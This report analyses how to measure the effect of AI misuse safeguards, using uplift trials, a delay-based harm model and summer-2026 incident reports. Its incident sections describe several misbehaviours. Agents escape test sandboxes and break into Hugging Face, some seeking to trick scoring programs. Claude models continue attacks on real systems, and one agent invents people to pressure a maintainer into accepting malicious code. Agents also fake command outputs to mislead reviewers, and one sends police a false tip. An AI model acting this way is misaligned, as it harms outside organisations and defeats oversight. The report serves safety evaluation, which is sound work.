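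Anthropic now releases some models in two forms. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic wrote in its system card for an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also reported that Fable 5 performed about as well on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, because its filters detect such tasks and pass them to Opus 4.8.

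A user whom Fable blocks may therefore still get an answer from an older model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 likewise sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. When the older model answers, the user loses only what Fable's answer would have added.

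In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared probably prevented no harm, and anyone measuring safety by the number of blocks would have wrongly concluded that Fable had become less safe.

### Turning delay into an estimate of harm

Red-teamers can measure how long it takes to get past a safeguard, but that doesn't show how much harm the delay prevents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a model that connects that time to the harm prevented, as part of a larger argument that a system is safe enough to release.

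The model covers novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts an attempt only if the person works on it for more than two weeks. The expected harm in a year is:

R = a × D × P

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, and *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. That probability depends on how long people keep trying. If *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends *t* days, and *f(t)* describes how the time that people are willing to spend is distributed, then:

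P = ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the success rates for different lengths of time, weighting each by how many people would spend that long.

Uplift in this model is a difference in expected harm rather than a ratio:

uplift = R_post − R_none

R_post is the harm when people have the protected system, and R_none is the harm when they don't have the system at all. The paper's formula for R_none uses the success curve for the unprotected model. This appears to be a misprint, because under the paper's definitions it should use the curve without AI. As printed, the uplift would compare the protected model with the unprotected one. Safeguards that cause delay can only lower the success rate, so the uplift could never be above zero, however dangerous the system was.

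Safeguards enter the model as added time. Suppose that someone with an unprotected model completes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r/Q* days. If getting past the safeguards takes another *E(r)* days in total, the person reaches the same point later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

For example, at two requests a day, 60 requests take 30 days. If safeguards add half a day to each request, they take 60 days. Someone who gives up after 60 days then has the same chance of success as they would have had after 30 days with an unprotected model.

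The developer estimates *E(r)* by giving red-teamers a set of harmful requests and recording how many they fulfil over time. Repeatedly closing the red-teamers' accounts would leave them little time to look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest letting them continue and adding the delay each ban would have caused to the recorded time. A separate team estimates that delay by trying to get round the identity checks for new accounts.

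### A worked example

All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt some large-scale harm, each spends exactly 60 days on the attempt, and each success causes 1,000 units of damage. Without AI, 0.1% of attempts succeed, and with an unprotected model, 1.0% do. Expected harm is 100 units a year without AI (100 × 1,000 × 0.001) and 1,000 units with the unprotected model, so the model's uplift, the expected harm it adds, is 900 units a year.

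Now suppose that safeguards double the time each request takes. People get only 30 days' worth of help, so their success rate falls to what it would be after 30 days with the unprotected model, say 0.3%. Expected harm is then 300 units, so the safeguards have removed 700 of the 900 units of uplift.

If people can instead find a reusable bypass in two days, they have 58 days left to use the model almost as if it were unprotected. Their success rate is then about 0.96%, and the safeguards remove only 40 units. The table also includes a case in which the developer fixes each bypass after ten days and people need two more days to find another. That gives them 50 days of use and a success rate of, say, 0.8%.

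| Situation | Success rate | Expected harm a year | Uplift | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 100 | 0 | n/a |
| Unprotected model | 1.0% | 1,000 | 900 | 0% |
| Every request takes twice as long | 0.3% | 300 | 200 | 78% |
| One bypass, found in two days, lasts | 0.96% | 960 | 860 | 4% |
| Each bypass lasts ten days | 0.8% | 800 | 700 | 22% |

In this example, whether an attacker has to beat the safeguard once or repeatedly matters more than how hard it is to beat the first time. Two days is already much longer than the roughly seven hours AISI's experts needed for one of the more robust models, although a novice working alone might need far longer than an expert. Monitoring, account bans and quick fixes can be valuable because they make an attacker repeat the work of beating the safeguard.

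The number of attempts and the damage per success don't affect the last column, because they cancel out of the formula for the share removed. Both are very hard to estimate, so this helps the developer, which could be wrong about the damage by a factor of ten and still be right that its safeguards remove most of the uplift. But it would need both numbers to claim that the remaining harm is below some fixed level.

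When a bypass becomes public, harm doesn't rise immediately, because people need time to use it. Clymer and colleagues simulated safeguards that suddenly stop working against a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit. That gives the developer time to respond, but they assumed that causing harm takes weeks of work. If a few answers were enough to cause harm, the developer might not notice until after it had happened.

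### Where the model could mislead

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and say that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can choose cautious values, so that the errors overstate the risk. This is difficult for some assumptions. For instance, the model holds the number of attempts fixed, but an AI that makes a crime look feasible might lead more people to try it. Refusals might lead fewer people to try, in which case the model underestimates the benefit of safeguards.

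The model also assumes that people make the same requests in the same order, whether or not the system is protected. In practice they would probably look elsewhere for whatever is hard to get from a protected system. If the safeguards slowed people down enough, they would stop using the AI and go back to the 0.1% success rate they had without it, so harm wouldn't fall below 100 units however strong the safeguards became.

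The test requests also have to resemble those that attackers would make. An attacker can cause harm by combining requests that each look harmless, as *Script Kiddie Uplift* found for cyberattacks by novices.

### Biology trials with novices

The model needs success rates with and without AI. The best way to estimate them is to randomly assign some people to use AI and compare their results with those of people without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Anthropic found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial with 30 experts and no evidence of uplift in a 2025 laboratory trial, which had only eight participants. Another trial reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

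*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

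Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes would have given the AI group the higher rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI access cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or making success about two and a half times as likely.

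The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They estimate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, they fitted a model that combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (That this interval and the earlier one share an upper end is a coincidence.)

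Finding no significant difference doesn't establish that there is none. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would be worrying, and claiming safety only if the data rule out an uplift that large. They give a ratio of 5 as an example. Hong and colleagues' interval for the core tasks rules out a ratio of 5 but not a ratio of 2. Researchers have to choose the threshold before seeing the results, because afterwards they could easily pick one that gives the answer they want.

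The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial provides little evidence about whether filters reduce harm. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which would make a real attempt harder. The more important limitation is that participants used mid-2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which developers have since replaced several times.

### Why computer tasks gave a different answer

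Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result with models from about the same time. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

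The type of task probably explains much of the gap. An AI can answer a question about cells, but it can only advise someone doing lab work. Hong and colleagues found that participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it. When a task depended on choosing the right genetic material, the models often gave wrong answers that novices may not have known enough to spot.

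Participants may also have gained less uplift because they used the models poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI often scored higher alone than novices did with its help. In the laboratory trial, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although people who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Uplift could rise if users get better at working with AI, even with the same models.

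The safeguards seem to have done little in the computer study. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to both legitimate and harmful uses. They were reporting how easy it felt, and much of that information may be harmless in most people's hands. Still, the result gives little support to the claim that those models' safeguards kept such knowledge from novices.

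### Cyberattacks before and after AI agents

The UK's AISI commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to run a similar trial for hacking. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people three practice attacks to carry out from beginning to end, and let half of them use AI (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Most of the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, and hardly anyone completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

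On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. AI helped novices most with the early questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think this help gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to go on. If so, AI changes how long people persist as well as how fast they progress. Clymer and colleagues' model leaves out the effect on persistence because it assumes that people will spend the same amount of time with or without AI.

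The trial also offers rare data on how safeguards slow users down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those, or about one in five AI users overall, needed three or more follow-up messages. The researchers say the extra effort made participants less efficient, but they don't report how many attacks the refusals stopped.

These results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Writing the prompts took no real knowledge of hacking, and people stepped in only when processes stalled. In the original trial, most participants had failed the harder challenges after eight hours with a chatbot.

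A trial of people using chatbots would have missed this, so it is useful to test the AI alone. However, the challenges had no defenders, and a real company might notice an intruder. Such tests also don't measure how AI may help defenders find and fix weaknesses.

Running a new trial for every model would be slow and expensive. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on uplift trials, and their suggested remedies include shared libraries of standard tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. But the biology studies show that predictions based on computer tasks could be badly wrong about laboratory work. Researchers would first need more trials like Hong and colleagues' to make better predictions.

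### The exercises for Claude Mythos 5.2

For its newest models, Anthropic relies partly on exercises in which teams use the model to produce plans and experts grade them. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 on his Substack, thezvi. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in another.

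If the teams took about 16 hours, or two working days, the model made them roughly 7.5 times as fast (15/2), compared with about 4.2 times for Opus 5.5. These figures are graders' estimates and participants' opinions, not comparisons with people working without AI. People often misjudge how long a task would have taken them another way. The increase between models is better evidence than either figure alone, if the tasks and graders were similar.

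A plan produced faster may still not work. No plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the system card describes frequent errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea was. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns helping well-resourced teams make new kinds of weapon. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know what score would have changed the decision.

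MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, found that the same decision for Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on the model's failures of judgement and originality in such exercises. These failures do limit uplift, but later models could overcome them, and a system card that describes them in general terms doesn't show how close a model is to overcoming them.

### What a trial of the safeguards would need

The trials by Hong, Zhang, Aguirre and their colleagues estimate what AI adds, but not how much of that safeguards remove, because none of them compares a protected model with an unprotected version of the same one. Measuring this would require three groups: one without AI, one with the unprotected model and one with the protected model. Anthropic's 2024 trial came closer, with three groups and two versions of Claude 3, one trained to be both helpful and harmless and one trained only to be helpful. But with 30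 participants, it could have detected only a very large difference.

Such a trial would have to be large if success is rare. For two groups with success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the usual approximation for the number of people in each is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the protected model led to 5% success and the unprotected one to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group, or roughly 1,300 for all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues had about 76 in each group and needed a laboratory for eight weeks. Researchers could use a smaller trial if they measured progress through the steps instead of final success, but they would then have to show that slower progress leads to less harm.

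### Switching to other models

Someone who can't get an answer from one model may try another. In the worked example, suppose a freely available model would give attackers a 0.5% chance of success. If the stronger model's safeguards became perfect and all attackers switched to this model, expected harm would fall from 1,000 units to 500. It would fall to 100 if they all carried on without AI, and to 340 if 60% switched and the rest carried on without AI (0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 100).

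A developer could argue that its safeguards hardly matter because users can switch to another model. Suppose two companies offer equally capable unprotected models. If only one adds perfect safeguards and everyone switches to the other, harm stays at 1,000 units. Each company could truthfully say that protecting its own model alone would achieve nothing, but if both did it, harm would fall to 100. Measuring uplift only against what is currently available can therefore miss the harm that the models cause together.

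The RAND results suggest that switching to another model is a realistic worry for at least some cyberattacks. Sperisen and colleagues point out that attention had focused on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public, while publicly available models could already solve their challenges. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore couldn't have put those challenges out of reach, but it may have prevented harder attacks that the public models couldn't carry out.

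Open-weight models are a bigger problem than closed ones because nobody can close an account or fix a bypass once a copy runs on someone else's computer. If an open-weight model is as capable as a closed one, an attacker who knows how to run it has little reason to spend two days looking for a bypass in the closed one.

The usual reply is that many people won't make the effort. In Clymer and colleagues' model, people differ in how much time they will spend, so a delay that barely hinders a determined attacker could use up most of a less committed attacker's time. Running an open-weight model may also require skills or equipment that a chatbot user doesn't have. Even in Hong and colleagues' trial, where participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, 25 of 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions.

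That comparison is limited evidence, because someone who wants to kill people may be more persistent than a student with a summer job. The technical barriers are also falling. Sperisen and colleagues note that installing Claude Code may still daunt some people, but that a chatbot can help them do it. None of these trials measured how many people gave up after a refusal or went to another model. Knowing that would make it much clearer how much blocking achieves.

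Delay has some value even if everyone eventually switches. If an open-weight model as capable as the closed one appears ten months later, perfect safeguards on the closed model could prevent up to 750 units of harm in the meantime (900 × 10/12). After that, they would prevent harm only if people had used the ten months to prepare. Fixing known software flaws, for example, makes attacks less likely to succeed whichever model the attacker uses.

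## Evidence from incidents and real use

Events outside the laboratory can show whether a safeguard held when real harm was possible. In several separate cases in the summer of 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations. The testers had switched off many of the filters that protect the public versions of the models, so these cases mostly concern another safeguard, the isolation of the test from the outside world. The five premises behind a refusal also apply to isolation, with "the barrier blocks" replacing "the model declines".

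### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws in what it called "a highly isolated environment" (OpenAI, 2026). Agents in the test could use the network only to install software packages through an internal service. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, many of them looking for ways to trick the test's scoring program. They took credentials and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets.

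Premise 3 failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but it didn't withstand a sustained attack by the agents inside it. Other safeguards weren't running. OpenAI already monitored models' step-by-step reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests. A general claim that OpenAI monitored its agents' reasoning would therefore have been false for the tests in which the sandbox failed.

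OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a test built after the incident, it also found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them with hindsight. During its investigation, it improved its monitoring specifically to catch the behaviour in this incident, so the first result may overstate what the July version would have caught.

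An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Staff made repairs and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had rebuilt the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

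METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July, which excludes the warnings in May. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and they did not see OpenAI's report before its publication. No independent party has therefore confirmed OpenAI's account of what its monitors would have caught.

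Safeguards on other companies' models also hindered the response. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, a case of over-refusal. Its staff instead used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

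Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. The declared safeguard did not exist, so the argument fails before premise 1 is considered. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

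Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. It extracted credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that it might be on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The research model was the newest of the three, which is consistent with newer models behaving better, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents in different scenarios aren't a controlled comparison.

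Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour. The claim is plausible, since those safeguards include filters for cyberattacks, but the company gives no test results to support it.

### AISI's 122 test runs

The UK's AISI had a similar experience days later. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

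AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to find out the most that the models could do. The results therefore don't measure how the deployed products behave, and they don't show that those products' filters failed. The agents didn't escape from their sandbox, but this is weak evidence that the sandbox could contain them, because according to AISI none of them tried to break out.

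The safeguard that failed was an assumption about the models. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether safety-trained models needed such instructions. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Premise 2 failed here because experience with weaker models wasn't representative of how the new ones would behave.

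OpenAI describes the instructions differently. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, both unsanctioned actions by its model involved using the internet in ways the test's prompt forbade. The two accounts may refer to different instructions. The difference matters because an agent that breaks a stated rule is more worrying than one that was given no rule, and stated rules had a large effect in Anthropic's Siren tests.

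In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These percentages are unreliable as general rates, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public platform for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. Repeating the exercise without these faults could give very different figures.

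### Two consumer products

Failures in ordinary use are often less visible because there may be no break-in to detect. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide helpline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Premise 2 fails if the developer relies on single-message tests. The statement is credible because a company has little reason to invent such a weakness, but OpenAI did not say how often the safeguards failed this way.

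In January 2026, the social network X announced that it had stopped Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then gave Grok photos of themselves and their colleagues. It still produced sexualised images for most of their requests, including some in which they stated that the person had not consented. Premise 1 failed in the reporters' test because Grok did not decline the kind of request the announcement covered.

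A retest like this takes little effort and can refute a claim that a product no longer does something. It can't show how often users succeed, because the reporters chose the requests. It also provides little evidence about products or versions they didn't try, so a retester should record the app, account type and date for each result.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed more cases, which were less serious than the break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that Claude's actions included submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on web pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The table compares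 how quickly people noticed the false tip and the other test failures.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | From 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 19 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April 2026 | Anthropic | 23–24 July |
| A fourth Anthropic incident | January 2026 | Anthropic | August or early September |
| AISI's test runs | 25–28 July 2026 | AISI | 28 July |
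| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | The police, whose system marked it as spam | 28 September |

None of these discoveries came from a system built to watch the test as it ran. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and OpenAI's picked up odd use of credentials. Anthropic found its incidents by reading old records. It tried to contact the organisations affected by the first three incidents but could reach only two, and neither had noticed anything.

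The false tip did little damage because the police department's spam filter stopped it, not because of any safeguard on Claude. Anthropic's instructions for the task banned logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic describes the impact of these cases as minimal, while the police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Someone who looked only at the outcome could wrongly credit Anthropic's safeguards.

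### Why incident counts are weak evidence

An incident can disprove a claim that something can't happen, and a detailed account of one can show which safeguard failed. Counting incidents is much less informative. The number that the public hears about is roughly:

R = N × q × d

Here *N* is the number of occasions on which harm could occur, *q* is the chance of harm on each occasion, and *d* is the share of harms that somebody notices and reports. A safeguard is supposed to lower *q*, but changes in *N* or *d* can also change *R*.

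Suppose two companies each have a million risky occasions a year. Company A causes harm on 100 of them and reports half of those harms. Company B causes harm on 200 but looks for harm less carefully, and reports a tenth. The public hears of 50 incidents at Company A and 20 at Company B, so the more dangerous company appears safer.

Anthropic's figures show how hard it is to choose *N*. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. The company later found that this search had missed some runs with internet access, including the January incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is about one in 120 million. The rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500, although Claude's behaviour had not changed, because the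 wider search included many transcripts in which the agent may have had no chance to break into anything. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which the agent could have reached a real system and had a reason to attack it.

The share of harms that people report (*d*) also changes. The disclosures clustered in late July and early August 2026, partly because OpenAI's announcement had led Anthropic to look. A chart of the incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden increase, though the earliest took place in January. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Many of these incidents would presumably have attracted little attention otherwise.

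METR's catalogue also has a bias that more publicity would not remove, because the better an agent hides its actions, the less likely the case is to appear in the catalogue. METR (2026) grades each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and by what it did to avoid detection. Greenblatt reports that in the Hugging Face investigation, more than 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs that agents had deliberately produced to make it look as if they had run a different command. The false outputs that the investigators saw were crude and easy to spot, but that is also what we would expect if they had missed the more convincing ones.

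Even what counts as one incident is unclear. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covers the break-ins at three organisations together. They could reasonably count as one incident, as three, or as six, the number of runs involved. The entry's AI-generated summary dates the events to April–July 2026. Anthropic disclosed the January case eight days after the date on the entry.

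Prevented harms are even harder to count, because they usually leave no trace. If a fraudster gives up after a model refuses to help, nobody files an incident report. The developer may have a record of the refusal, but it would look the same if the fraudster had gone to another model or if the user had been a novelist researching a plot. Incident databases therefore include cases where safeguards failed but almost none where they worked, so they can't show by themselves whether safeguards do more good than harm.

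### Auditing a sample of real conversations

A developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing conversations at random and having people judge them. The developer then knows how many conversations were checked and doesn't depend on anyone complaining. But serious failures are rare. If reviewers read 3,000 conversations and find none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, that limit still allows up to about 10,000 failures a day.

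Reviewers can learn more if they sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately. Suppose a filter flags 100,000 of the 10 million, and reviewers judge 20% of a sample of those to be harmful. They also read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find five harmful ones. The estimates are:

- harmful and flagged: 100,000 × 0.20 = 20,000
- harmful and missed: 9,900,000 × 5/10,000 = 4,950

The filter caught about 80% of the harmful conversations (20,000/24,950). The estimate of how many it missed rests on only five cases, so the true share caught could plausibly be from about 63% to 93%, even if the estimate of 20,000 caught is exact. Reviewing only flagged conversations would have shown how many flags were false alarms, but nothing about what the filter missed.

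This kind of audit can test premise 2 directly, because the requests come from real users. It also intrudes on users' privacy, since many people tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read. It can't settle premises 4 and 5, because the conversation doesn't show what else the user could have consulted or what they did afterwards.

Anthropic used programs to screen all 481 million transcripts in its search, instead of having people read a sample. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found no further serious incidents, which is reassuring only if it would have caught them. It did find all four known incidents again, but a search that catches 47% of such cases would find four out of four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The searchers also knew what those four looked like. Planting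 a few hundred varied, realistic fakes among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of what the search misses.

### Comparing before and after a change

When a developer adds or removes a safeguard, it can measure the effect on harm. Simply comparing harm before and after can mislead, because other things change too. Suppose that complaints about fake intimate images made with one app fall from 400 a month to 150 after it adds a restriction. If complaints about a similar app with no new restriction fall by 20% over the same period, the first app would probably have had about 320 complaints a month anyway. The restriction then accounts for about 170 of the monthly drop of 250.

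Even this estimate assumes that the restriction did not affect the second app. If some users moved there after the restriction, its complaints would have fallen less than they otherwise would have, making the restriction look more effective than it was. Total complaints across all such apps would be a better measure of harm, though harder to collect. A new filter can also help the developer detect more cases, so recorded misuse may rise even as real misuse falls.

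The best version of this method is a randomised rollout, in which the new safeguard applies to a random half of accounts for a few weeks. The developer has to randomise by account because, if it randomised by conversation, a user could retry in a new conversation and might land in the unprotected group. It then compares outcomes that don't depend on the safeguard itself, such as confirmed reports from victims or banks. A rollout can show that a safeguard caused a fall in measured harm, which neither an audit nor an incident report can do. It works only for harms that are common enough to count and that somebody can trace to an account. Nobody could use it for biological weapons. It would also be wrong to withhold a safeguard that the developer already has good reason to think saves lives.

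### Misuse reports and near misses

Developers also publish accounts of misuse they have caught. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had disrupted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, and its investigation uncovered an espionage campaign. Such a report is good evidence that people attempt this kind of misuse and that the developer's monitoring can detect it. It also shows that the earlier safeguards didn't stop the campaign from starting. It can't show what share of campaigns the monitoring detects, because the developer reports only those it found.

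A second, independent source of detections would help. If the developer finds *n₁* misusing accounts, outside investigators find *n₂*, and *m* accounts appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is:

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For instance, if the developer finds 40 criminals' accounts, outsiders find 30, and 12 are on both lists, the developer caught 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all such accounts, the total is about 100. Biologists use this approach to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an account more likely to be on the other. In practice, careless criminals are easier for everyone to catch, so the true total would probably be higher and the developer's share lower.

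Near misses are failures that caused no harm because something else stopped them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives an example from August 2026. A review of recent tests found misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. A near miss can show which layer failed and which held, so near misses are some of the best available evidence on whether layers fail independently. They should also be more common than disasters, so developers can learn from them sooner.

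Their number is as hard to interpret as the number of incidents, since a developer that looks harder will record more. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to systematically log misbehaviour by agents and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A good log would also record what people did about each warning. OpenAI had evidence of forbidden internet access about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but it didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A log of alerts and pauses could show whether they do.

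## Safety cases: connecting the evidence to the claim

Refusal tests, red-teaming, uplift trials and incident logs each provide evidence for part of the claim that a system is safe enough to release. Someone still has to explain why the evidence together supports the whole claim. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

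### The four parts of a safety case

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In other industries, companies traditionally showed that their products were safe by following fixed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because it didn't encourage companies to look for every danger in their own systems. With a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

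Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The examples come from their sketch of a case for an AI model.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | States what "safe enough" means | Less than a one-in-ten-million chance a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
| Argument | Explains why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective | The model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries |
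| Evidence | Supports each claim in the argument | Capability tests, red-teamers' reports, consultations with experts |
| Scope | States when the argument applies | Public access with monitoring, until better tools or further training improve the model beyond a stated margin |

The objective of a safety case has to be about outcomes. "We followed the industry standard" and "We used the best available tests" describe what the developer did, and both can be true of a dangerous system. A safety case also needs an argument, missing from many system cards, for why a given score means that the system is safe.

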